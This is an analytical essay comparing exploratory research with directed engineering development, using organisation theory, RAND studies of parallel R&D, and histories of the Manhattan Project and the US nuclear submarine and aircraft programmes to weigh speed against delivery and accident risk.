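# Exploratory research and engineering development: how the way an institution works affects the pace and risk of new technology

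## Exploratory research and engineering development: what differs and how to compare them

In exploratory research, an institution funds many small lines of work, lets its researchers choose most of them, and sets neither a product nor a deadline. In engineering development, managers specify a product and a deadline, divide the job into tasks, direct those tasks centrally, and test the results against requirements. This section compares how quickly and how safely the two approaches produce new technology.

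Governments face that choice now. In late 2025 the US Department of Energy announced the Genesis Mission, a programme to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across its national laboratories. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) recounts that Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, one of the mission's architects, has compared its ambition to the Apollo programme and its urgency to the Manhattan Project. Both of those projects had a fixed goal, and it is far from clear whether a mission to speed up discovery in general can work the same way.

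### The two modes

Exploratory mode and engineering mode differ most plainly on five points.

| | Exploratory mode | Engineering mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work | Largely the researchers | Central managers, working back from the goal |
| What counts as success | Learning something that others can use | Meeting the requirements, on time and within budget |
| How money arrives | As a grant or standing budget, with few conditions on results | In stages, as the project passes milestones |
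| Team size | One person or a small group on each line | Hundreds or thousands of people on divided tasks |
| What happens to a failed line | It ends cheaply, and its findings may help someone else | Other tasks depend on it, so managers repair it, switch to a backup or delay the whole |

Comparing exploratory research with engineering development requires measuring both pace and output. Pace is the time from a stated starting point to a working or usable technology. A common starting point is the proof of principle, the first demonstration that the underlying effect or method works. Output is everything the institution produced, including knowledge and by-products that other people used. Counting only intended products would undervalue exploratory work, since much of its value lies outside them.

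Most institutions mix exploratory research with engineering development. The US National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative, described in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), pursues breakthrough science but pays by milestone, as an engineering programme would. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) reviewed job descriptions and company accounts from six AI developers and found researchers who write large-scale production code and engineers who co-author papers. Job advertisements are weak evidence of how a laboratory runs, but the overlap appears at all six. A project can also change mode partway, typically when a small group gets something to work and its sponsors start asking for a delivery date.

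### What organisation theory adds

The usual terms for this trade-off come from March's (1991) *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, which separates exploration (search, experiment and risk taking) from exploitation (refinement, efficiency and execution). Both draw on the same scarce resources. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its own results tends to drift towards it and may end up very good at an inferior method. The terms do not correspond exactly to exploratory research and engineering development. For example, a crash programme to build something that has never existed is still managed like exploitation.

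March backed the argument with a simulation. He gave an organisation a "code" of received beliefs about 30 facts, each true or false, and 50 members with beliefs of their own. Members gradually adopted the code, and the code shifted toward the beliefs of members who were right more often than it was. When members conformed quickly, the organisation settled down sooner but knew less at the end, because the code could improve only through members who still disagreed with it. March tested this only in simulation, but if real institutions behave the same way, strong central direction brings earlier agreement but leaves the institution knowing less in the end.

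March's other model concerns races. Against a single rival, a higher average performance always improves the chance of winning, and variability makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant. Several independent projects may therefore do worse on average than one coordinated effort and still have a better chance of coming first. March called the coordinated effort's smaller chance "the price of reliability". The argument also applies to contests in which a high place is enough, but variability hurts a competitor who mainly wants to avoid finishing near the bottom. A sponsor who has no rivals to beat and only needs a working device by a certain year may be right to choose the coordinated effort.

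In *The Management of Innovation*, Burns and Stalker (1961) studied the internal organisation of companies in Scotland and northern England that were trying to enter electronics after the Second World War. In what they called a mechanistic system, each person has a precisely defined job, instructions run down a hierarchy, and only the people at the top see the whole. In an organic system, people redefine their tasks as they go, consult sideways as well as upwards, and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. Both systems caused frustration. In the mechanistic system, a design engineer said, designers hand a drawing to production and from then on regard any fault in it as an annoyance caused by somebody else. Managers in organic firms were often anxious about what their jobs were.

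Burns and Stalker thought that mechanistic systems suit stable conditions and organic systems suit changing ones, and concluded that "there is no optimum type of management system". They also insisted that the two systems are ends of a scale, that many firms use both, and that a firm may swing between them. Later research has not settled how well each system suits the conditions they matched it to, partly because researchers have measured the two systems inconsistently, as Kessler, Nixon and Nord found in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* (2017). Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer argue in *Dusty Books* (2018) that most readers have missed Burns and Stalker's real subject, which is how hard firms find it to change from one system to the other. That difficulty matters here because an institution can stay in the wrong system for years after its managers have noticed that conditions have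 changed.

### Plans and surprises

Some of the best early evidence on planned development comes from economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) draws on about fifty case studies of military projects and contrasts them with bridge building, where engineers can study the site, traffic and stresses beforehand and seldom have to redesign much. Of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines from those planned, five needed extensive airframe changes, and three went into service in quite different roles from those planned. Only one had both the technology and the role its planners had intended.

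By the end of the war, engineers already understood the principles of almost all the radars in Klein's cases. Yet in ten of the twelve programmes that he and his colleagues examined, spending after the first full-scale test was several times the spending before it, and most of the later money went on making the equipment reliable. These cases suggest that most of the engineering can remain to be done even when the science is well understood, though Klein wanted more evidence and his cases come from ambitious military projects.

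De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, sort such surprises by what a team could have known. Variation is the small scatter around any schedule, which a manager can absorb with spare time and money. Foreseeable uncertainty covers events that the team can list in advance but that may not happen, such as wet soil on a building site, and the team can handle these with contingency plans. Unforeseeable uncertainty covers problems that nobody on the project could have listed, so no contingency plan exists for them. A long risk register may do harm if it leads everyone to believe that it is complete.

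Their example is Circored, a process for turning iron ore into briquettes with hot hydrogen. The German company Lurgi had developed it and proved it in a laboratory prototype. In 1997 Lurgi and Cleveland Cliffs, an American company with mining experience that wanted to operate the plant, began to build at full scale, with detailed lists of risks and countermeasures. The first phase of the start-up, in February 1999, went very well. Then one fault after another appeared, each just downstream of the last, and hardly any were on the lists. The project manager kept telling the board that the next repair would fix the plant. By spring 2000 the board had lost faith and the project had new leaders. By March 2001 the plant was running, a technical success that competitors had failed to match. De Meyer and colleagues think the board should have asked what the team had learned and which problem came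 next, instead of tracking progress against the plan. The mistake seems to be common. For *Managing Project Uncertainty*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the same three researchers followed 16 projects over five years and found that managers consistently failed to tell the kinds of uncertainty apart.

### Parallel approaches

When a sponsor cannot predict which design will work, it can fund several at once and choose or combine them later. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that this can be cheaper than committing early to the wrong design. He concluded that it makes sense when the advance sought is large, nobody can tell which alternative is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. He used the atomic bomb project as an example.

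Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes a numerical example Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. With n independent prototypes, the chance that at least one reveals a good design is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which can be used to calculate the expected cost and time.

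| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Gain from the last one added | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points | $90.0m | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points | $88.0m | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | 14 points | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | 9 points | $96.5m | 43.9 months |

The second prototype saves more than it costs, but the return shrinks with each one after that. The third saves about four months for about $3 million, and the fourth saves under three months for nearly $6 million. If a month's delay costs the air force $1 million, three is the best number. Lenfle (2011) reports in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that RAND's wider work also found little to gain beyond three or four trials.

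Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, in which the air force tests one prototype at a time and stops at the first good one. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months, which makes it cheaper but slower than every option in the table. Small university groups also typically try one approach at a time. But when a problem is important enough, many of these groups work on it at once, so different approaches proceed in parallel without anyone having planned it.

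This arithmetic assumes that the approaches fail independently. Suppose every approach relies on the same new alloy, which has a 50% chance of being useless, and each would have an 80% chance of success if the alloy were sound. One approach still has a 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 48% with two approaches, instead of the 64% it would be if they were independent, and just under 50% with three. Adding more can never raise it above 50%, because half the time the alloy is useless and they all fail. Assuming independence would put the chance at 87% with four approaches.

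Such hidden links are likely in practice. Scherer warns that a single organisation may favour certain technical approaches, so that its trials succeed or fail together. De Meyer and colleagues add that parallel trials yield less information when unknown factors interact strongly with known ones, because a team may be comparing designs by criteria that turn out not to matter. They advise doing some learning before making designs compete.

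Concurrency, another way to save time, means starting a later stage, such as building the factory, before the earlier stage is finished. It puts more money at risk on a single design, unlike parallel approaches, which spread the risk over several. Suppose an early start on the factory saves six months worth $10 million each, and a design change would require $200 million of rebuilding. Ignoring the time lost to rebuilding, the early start pays only if the chance of such a change is below 30%. It would have been a poor bet for a part as likely to change as the engines in Klein's fighters. Concurrency looks much better when the potential benefit is large and the deadline is real. A sponsor can also combine the two methods by building factories for several designs at once.

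### Two kinds of risk

In the literature on projects, "risk" nearly always means delivery risk, the chance that a project fails, or finishes late or over budget. This risk is high. De Meyer and colleagues cite a study of 60 large engineering projects in which 45% met most of their objectives, 19% fell short without a crisis, 16% needed restructuring and 20% were abandoned. These figures don't measure accident risk, which is the chance of harm during the work or from the technology in use. Whether a project finishes on time doesn't show whether the work or the resulting product is safe.

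Sometimes a manager can reduce delay only by raising the risk of an accident. At the Circored plant, every repair required days of cooling the equipment and clearing out explosive hydrogen before anyone could start work. This caused much of the delay, and skipping it would have been a way to get back on schedule. Operators of nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers keep accident risk down by knowing the correct state of every component and reacting at once to small deviations. But De Meyer and colleagues point out that a novel project has no steady state to return to, so this method does not work while a technology is new. Neither exploratory research nor engineering development looks inherently safer, because small trials limit the size of any one accident, while central direction makes it easier to hold everyone to the same safety rule.

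### The trap of readiness

Comparisons of actual cases have a selection problem. Institutions tend to adopt engineering mode when the science is ready, so readiness may explain the speed that people credit to management. Lenfle reports that Nelson thought that when time is not pressing, sponsors should do more background research before beginning development. Burns and Stalker likewise told managers to fit the form of organization to the conditions. To the extent that managers follow such advice, they use the two modes on different problems.

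The effect can be large. Suppose a ready problem takes five years and an unready one fifteen, whatever the mode of work. If 80% of engineering projects and 20% of exploratory ones tackle ready problems, the engineering projects will average 7 years and the exploratory ones 13, entirely because of readiness. Readiness is also hard to judge from the state of the science alone, as Klein's radars show. It depends too on the problem's surface area, meaning how far it divides into known parts that many people can work on at once. Another factor is whether the field has entered its runway, the period when the main ideas exist and a very large engineering project could finish the job within a few years.

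Some comparisons suffer less from this than others. Comparing two programmes that started from the same science at about the same time, such as the American efforts to put nuclear reactors into submarines and aircraft, holds the basic physics constant, though not the difficulty of the job. An institution that changes mode partway through keeps many of its people and much of its knowledge. The most useful cases may be projects that went into engineering mode before the science was ready, because of a war or a political deadline. If the mode itself makes work faster, these projects should also have moved somewhat faster.

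Comparisons of speed also depend on when timing starts and which projects are counted. Timing a technology from its proof of principle leaves out the years of exploration that produced the proof, so engineering mode looks faster than it is. Counting only finished projects has a similar effect for whichever mode abandons more projects. Luck also affects any single case. Ord (2022), writing about the lessons of the atomic bomb, calls the development of a world-changing technology "complex and stochastic", with no guarantee that it would go the same way twice.

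## The atomic bomb, 1939–1946

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, has become a byword for any large government push towards a new technology. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) observed that somebody calls for a new one almost every week, whether for cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements.

The science behind the atomic bomb was new and public. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them, and within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained the process, which they called fission. A splitting atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. Hahn published the finding almost at once, and by the spring of 1939 physicists in several countries were discussing bombs.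 The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery.

### Five programmes

All five major powers of the Second World War worked on fission. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) treats their programmes as something of a natural experiment, since each started from the same discovery and only one produced a bomb before the war ended. The table combines his account with Gosling's short official history, *The Manhattan Project* (1999).

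| Country | Scale of the work | Main obstacles | Position in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small until 1942, then by far the largest | Three slow years under a committee | One bomb tested, two dropped |
| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | No industry to spare in wartime | Had merged its work with the American project |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Lost scientists, a measurement error, low priority after 1942 | No working reactor |
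| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, cut back after the German invasion; about 20 scientists in 1943 | Invasion, little uranium, a mistaken reactor layout | No working reactor; first bomb test in 1949 |
| Japan | About 100 researchers | Little uranium, growing shortages | Several particle accelerators |

In some of these programmes a single mistake went uncorrected for years. German and British physicists both tested graphite as a material for slowing the neutrons in a reactor, and both wrongly ruled it out. The Americans told the British about the error. The Germans never found it, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet physicists assumed an unsuitable reactor layout until they learned of the mistake through espionage in 1943. Ord points out that none of these steps was very hard, and that the damage came from never rechecking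 them. Small programmes are probably more likely to leave such mistakes uncorrected, because one group's measurement may be the only one. But the Americans also held a mistaken assumption about the bomb for two years, until the British corrected it.

The five programmes were far from independent. Britain gave the Americans its results and later sent scientists to work with them. Soviet spies sent home thousands of pages, which may have saved the Soviet programme a year or two. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called British help "helpful but not vital", but elsewhere wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. The countries also differed in more than how they organised the work. The United States, for example, was the richest and had an ocean on either side.

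### The slow American start

In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. It first spent money in February 1940, when it provided $6,000. In 1939 and 1940 physicists in university laboratories did most of the work, choosing their own research directions and relying largely on money from private foundations. Federal funding then grew, but the research stayed spread across the universities.

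This was close to exploratory mode, and many of the scientists found it maddeningly slow. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned in early 1941 for a faster pace. Vannevar Bush, who by then oversaw the government's war research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its committee reported in May and again in July, but could not promise him anything useful for the war either time. In the same months, however, a Berkeley group under Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium, a new element that offered a second route to a bomb and that a crash programme launched in 1939 could not have included in its plans.

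In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years. Accounts of what happened next differ. In Ord's version, Briggs filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, then flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered, and told Lawrence about the results. In Gosling's version, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had a draft of the report in July and started work immediately, and by 9 October Bush was briefing Roosevelt.

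Both accounts could be true, since Briggs may have kept one copy to himself while Bush read another, but they suggest different lessons. Ord describes a programme that one stubborn visitor, Oliphant, rescued, and he lists Bush among the people who held it back. Gosling describes a series of small commitments and writes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project". Gosling's account fits the dates better, though Oliphant may well have saved some months.

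Roosevelt approved the effort in January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By Ord's count, the government spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942, when Groves took over, and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

### Germany after 1942

In the first half of 1942, German reactor research was level with American research or slightly ahead. That April, a German test reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before an American one did. But the German army had already given up the project, passing it to the Reich Research Council in January. From then on, the directors of about nine institutes mostly set their own aims. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist among them, later put the project's total cost at about a thousandth of what the Americans spent, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*.

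Historians disagree about why German uranium research stayed small. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* treats the army's decision as reasonable because the research deserved laboratory support, but a bomb needed a huge industrial effort and would not come soon. The Atomic Heritage Foundation stresses the shortage of men and raw materials, which led the head of military research to require that work be certain to bring benefits soon. Heisenberg said that Germany's leaders expected the war to end early and forbade any major project without quick results. Yet the same leaders chose to pay for a rocket programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so Germany could fund a very large engineering effort.

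The physicists also asked for very little. According to a story in a lecture published by the South African Military History Society, the armaments minister Albert Speer asked a scientist in 1942 how much money he needed, was told 50,000 Reichsmark, and concluded that nothing of military use would come of the project soon. The lecture's claim that the army withdrew as a result can't be right, since the army had handed over the project months before. But the small request may help to explain why nobody reversed that decision. Heisenberg recognised after the war that the neutron result had been the moment to argue for a much larger programme, and that he and his colleagues had not done so.

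The most disputed point is whether the German scientists held back on purpose. According to the Deutsches Museum, the idea that they had never wanted a bomb took hold in the 1950s. Robert Jungk made the claim in a popular book, and eighteen prominent scientists, including Heisenberg, then made it more believable by publicly refusing to work on nuclear weapons for West Germany. PBS rejects the idea that the German scientists slowed or diverted the wartime research, but adds that most of them did not push very hard. Some historians still argue that the scientists, and even the army's weapons office, avoided progress so as not to attract political interest.

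How much the German case can show about exploratory research depends on whether the physicists deliberately held back. If they did, their slow progress is poor evidence about how such work is organised. If they went on doing research because nobody asked them for anything else, Germany is a fairly good example of what happens when a programme reaches a promising result and nobody has the job of turning it into a product. The second explanation seems more likely, but much of the evidence about motives comes from the physicists themselves after the war, when they had good reason to want to appear competent or innocent.

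### Building before the research was finished

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that is extremely hard to separate from the common form because the two are chemically identical. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and chemists can separate it much more easily. In May 1942 the American scientific committee was considering three methods for separating uranium (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation) and one for making plutonium, the reactor. It could not tell which of the four would work first, so it recommended pursuing them all as fast as possible. In a letter that Lenfle quotes, Conant had warned Bush that by dropping any of them they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

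The Army then took over construction. The first officer in charge put off buying a good site in Tennessee while he studied it further. Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, replaced him as head of the project on 17 September 1942. Within two days Groves had moved to buy the site and won a higher priority for scarce materials.

In October Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they had estimated the amount of material needed for each bomb. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him the estimate was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He went ahead even though the estimate was too imprecise for sensible factory planning.

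The boldest step came on 12 and 14 November 1942, when the project's two governing committees cancelled the centrifuge and sent the other three methods straight to full scale. Companies normally test a new process in a small pilot plant before building a factory, and *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account of the project, records that Bush's plans in December 1941 had still included pilot plants. On 1 December, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The whole plutonium route depended on a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago first achieved the next day.

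According to Gosling, Groves wanted the first unit of the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, running by July 1943. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury as a substitute. When operators started the first unit that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils short-circuited. In December Groves shut it down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second unit did little better, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Meanwhile, contractors were building a gaseous diffusion plant half a mile long, though nobody could yet make the porous barrier the process required.

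It is hard to say how much time this concurrency saved. Pilot plants might well have exposed the leaks and the faulty coils, but designing, building and running them would have taken time, quite possibly more than the four months the electromagnetic plant lost. The gaseous diffusion plant was riskier, because the entire building could have been useless without a barrier.

By the summer of 1944 no method was producing enough enriched uranium. Outside the project, the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing another process, thermal diffusion, for the Navy. Groves gave this work no direct aid because Roosevelt wanted the bomb to be an Army programme. The uranium committee had dismissed the process in 1940, and Bush and Conant had judged it too slow in 1942. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested using it only for a first, slight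 enrichment and passing the product to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build twenty-one copies of Abelson's plant.

By April 1945 the managers had settled on a chain in which thermal diffusion fed gaseous diffusion, and gaseous diffusion fed the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle thinks this chain probably saved the uranium route. He argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches missed the option of combining methods because they assumed that a manager must eventually choose one. The chain worked because every method produced the same substance at a different concentration, so one plant's output could be another's raw material. It also depended on a small research effort that the central managers had rejected and did not control.

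### Where the money went

Most of the money went on factories. These are Ord's shares of the total cost.

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium separation | 60% |
| Hanford, Washington: plutonium production | 20% |
| Los Alamos: bomb research and design | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Everything else, including aircraft, materials and overheads | 12% |

About two thirds of the money paid for construction and one third for operation. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand. Its total cost equalled only nine days of American war spending. Wellerstein concludes that the project was much more a work of engineering and construction than of science. Ord cautions against judging importance by budget, because scientists were cheap to employ, but there were very few good ones, and no amount of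 money could have produced many more by 1945.

The early plans greatly underestimated the cost. The MAUD committee had priced a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. Bush told Roosevelt in a December 1942 memorandum that the whole project might need $400 million, but it used about $2 billion. Wellerstein points out that secrecy hid the overrun, because Congress did not know what it was paying for. The memorandum's schedule was much more accurate. Bush thought that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. Groves had almost no limit on spending, so he could spend more to make up for delays, and much of the project's uncertainty led to higher costs rather than a later finish.

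### Los Alamos and the crisis of 1944

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 to turn fissile material into a weapon. The laboratory's official history, written just after the war and published as Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), *Manhattan District History*, describes the original task as "intensive and highly organized research" in a barely explored field, rather than ordinary development or engineering. Nobody could anticipate many of the problems until the work was well under way. But the laboratory also had a fixed product and a deadline, since the bomb had to be ready when the material was. Its work therefore did not fit neatly into either exploratory research or engineering development.

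The laboratory's organisation also mixed research and engineering practices. The Army normally protected secrets by telling each person only what the job required. The scientists thought this would cripple the work, and Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where staff members from every group heard about the laboratory's problems. Groves accepted it, chiefly for morale. On the advice of outside reviewers, however, the laboratory also added an engineering division to work with the physicists, according to the Department of Energy's *Basic Research at Los Alamos*.

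The laboratory's staff favoured a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, and expected it to work with either uranium or plutonium. At first, only a small group worked on the backup design, implosion, in which explosives compress the material. The first reactor-made plutonium arrived in April 1944 and was much less stable than the tiny samples that physicists had made earlier in a particle accelerator. By July, the physicists were sure that a gun-type bomb using this plutonium would fizzle because the reaction would start too early.

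According to Lenfle, the project had no bomb design that could use plutonium, and it lacked the material for the design it did have. The plutonium works at Hanford, which accounted for a fifth of the project's cost, would be worthless for the war unless implosion succeeded, and the Department of Energy's online history calls implosion a long shot at the time. The problem was discovered before Hanford had produced anything, but it could easily have been discovered later. The plutonium samples that revealed it came from a small reactor at Oak Ridge, which the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists as the pilot plant for plutonium production. In November 1942 the committees had decided to skip the pilot stage for plutonium as well, but DuPont developed this small plant anyway, in parallel with the full-scale works.

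Oppenheimer stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July. The next day he wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and might be wrong, so for a month the laboratory should keep the people and equipment needed to restart it. Within about two weeks he had reorganised the laboratory around implosion, with one new division to design and test the device and another for the explosives. On 7 August Groves gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable, promising a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. The uranium bomb was ready roughly on schedule, and the implosion test came about two weeks after the end of the quarter.

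Hawkins and colleagues split their official history at August 1944, a date they say marks the move "from research to development" as well as any other. They add that the work had no major break at that point and that they chose the date partly for convenience. The Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design* puts the shift late in 1944, when Los Alamos was taking on machinists, enlisted men and an experienced industrial engineer.

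August 1944 is an odd date for the shift from exploratory research to engineering development, because people were moving from the gun design, by then mostly an engineering problem, to implosion, which still needed basic research in areas that few of the physicists knew well. The main change that month was in who chose the research. Until then a group could follow a promising question about either design, but afterwards nearly everyone worked on parts of a single problem. The exception was a small group that Oppenheimer kept on fusion weapons throughout the war, though he knew these weapons could not be ready before it ended.

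The United States dropped the two bombs three days apart, which Ord takes as a sign of very accurate scheduling, helped by some coincidence. Managers could move money and people to whichever programme was falling behind. But the dates of the attacks only roughly indicate when each programme finished, because the laboratory had fixed the uranium bomb's design by February 1945 and then waited for enough material.

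Ord also notes that if physicists had foreseen the plutonium problem in 1942, the managers might have dropped the plutonium route, though it turned out to be the cheaper and more productive one. Early research usually helps a sponsor to choose, but here it might have led to the wrong choice.

### What haste cost

The cancelled centrifuge is the clearest technical loss. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with fairly minor improvements, and it proved about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. Ord blames the wartime engineers for settling on a basic design too early and then adjusting its details without rethinking it. That judgement is easier to make now than it was in November 1942, when parts of the test machine kept failing from vibration. It is also unclear whether a working centrifuge would have arrived before the war ended. The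 cancellation is easy to defend, but a handful of people could have kept working on the problem at almost no expense, as a few did on fusion.

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, one of a group of theorists meeting under Oppenheimer, realised that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. He wondered whether it might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, which would have killed everyone. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the group did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen. The reaction had seemed possible only because Teller's first assumptions were extremely cautious.

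Ord gives the scientists credit for checking but thinks the conditions were bad, because secrecy ruled out outside review and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to be possible. He suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem separately, and that another group should have been assigned to make the best case against going ahead. His main evidence that such experts can make large mistakes is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers had wrongly treated part of the fuel as inert, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

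One bad prediction can't establish how often such calculations fail, and estimating a bomb's power differs from showing that a reaction dies out with a wide margin. But Ord's demand for a second team seems right when everyone could die. Three years passed between Teller's question and the first test, so haste is a poor excuse for not having one. Secrecy was the greater obstacle. The German programme was in much less of a hurry and handled the question no better. Speer recalled that Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction might spread without limit, and that Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

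Los Alamos also had two fatal criticality accidents, in which nuclear material unexpectedly starts a chain reaction and releases a burst of radiation. On 21 August 1945 the physicist Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a metal brick onto an experimental assembly containing a plutonium core. He died 25 days later. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core when his screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory then began doing these experiments by remote control instead of by hand.

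Wartime haste explains these deaths only in part, because Japan had announced its surrender six days before the first accident, and the second came nine months later. Physicists had probably become used to working by hand when speed mattered most, and kept doing so after the urgency had passed. After Daghlian's death, the laboratory had a strong director and a clear chain of command, and could have required remote handling.

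### Physics, money and management

Physicists had published the main facts of fission by 1940, and nobody had to discover a new principle afterwards to make a bomb possible. But in 1942 they still had an enormous amount to learn. One estimate was good only to a factor of ten, and plutonium turned out to behave unlike its first samples. In the official report of 1945, the physicist Henry Smyth described gaps, inaccuracies and unverified assumptions, and called the subject in many respects "an art, rather than a science". These uncertainties weaken the view that the bomb came quickly because the physics was settled and the government paid whatever it cost, and that the way managers organised the work therefore made little difference.

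Knowing how to build a bomb was not enough to build one quickly. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about how the Americans had done it, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and even with the help of its spies it took four more years to test one. The American project had no one to copy, yet it produced a working bomb less than three years after Groves's appointment.

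The effect of money is much harder to separate from that of management, because the two changed within months of each other. The best clue is the period from January to September 1942. The project had a clear goal and ample funds, but scientific committees still ran most of it, and the Army officer in charge of construction was cautious. Research moved quickly, but the Tennessee site, the contracts with industry and the priority for materials mostly had to wait until Groves took over. This suggests that strong central management saved months at that stage, though a more decisive chairman with the same budget might also have saved some of that time.

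Firm central direction probably made its larger contribution in 1944, when someone had to recognize that three disappointing uranium enrichment processes could work as a chain, and to move most of Los Alamos from the plutonium gun to implosion in two weeks. Lenfle argues that this was possible only because Groves and Oppenheimer could see the whole project and had the authority to rearrange it. The separate German institutes had no one in that position. But Groves and Oppenheimer also needed alternatives to switch to, which they had because the project had paid for backups and the Navy had kept Abelson's work on thermal diffusion going. With a smaller budget they would have had fewer backups, and the same firm direction could have taken the project more quickly to a plutonium gun that did not work.

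## The nuclear submarine and the nuclear aircraft, 1946–1963

In 1946 the American armed forces began work on two nuclear-powered vehicles. The Navy wanted a submarine with a reactor that could run under water for weeks. Existing submarines had diesel engines, which need air, so they had to surface or raise a breathing tube that radar could detect. The Air Force, then part of the Army, wanted a bomber that could fly almost any distance without refuelling. Both services relied on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories, for their reactors.

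USS Nautilus first went to sea on nuclear power in January 1955. The aircraft programme ended in 1961, after fifteen years and about $1 billion, without a flight on nuclear power. The two programmes shared some contractors, but the aircraft was a much harder job.

### A submarine by 1 January 1955

Captain Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, led the submarine work from a joint Navy and AEC office now called Naval Reactors. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) is the official account. Rickover suggested the book, but Hewlett and Duncan had free access to the files and reached their own conclusions.

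In August 1949 the Navy formally asked for a nuclear propulsion plant ready to install in a submarine by 1955. Rickover took this to mean a complete submarine, ready to leave the shipyard on 1 January 1955. He had no authority over the Navy's shipbuilding schedule, but as an AEC official he could promise that the reactor would arrive on time, and the Navy did not want to receive it without a hull to put it in.

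The Navy's ship designers expected to run a prototype reactor for four months, then spend a year designing the submarine and three years building it. That would have taken until at least September 1956. Rickover chose to overlap these steps instead. His contractors built a full-scale prototype, Mark I, in the Idaho desert, inside a section of submarine hull and with the machinery laid out as it would be at sea. According to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, he found a coffee maker in the prototype during an inspection and ordered it removed.

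The shipyard laid the keel of Nautilus in June 1952. Mark I did not achieve a chain reaction until about the end of March 1953, according to the Naval Submarine League, more than a year after Rickover had said it would be complete. Nautilus still left for sea trials on 17 January 1955. If the Navy had waited for Mark I and then taken as long as its designers expected, the submarine would have been ready in about August 1957, so building the ship and the reactor concurrently seems to have saved around two and a half years. This was risky, because a physics problem with Mark I could have wasted the work on the ship.

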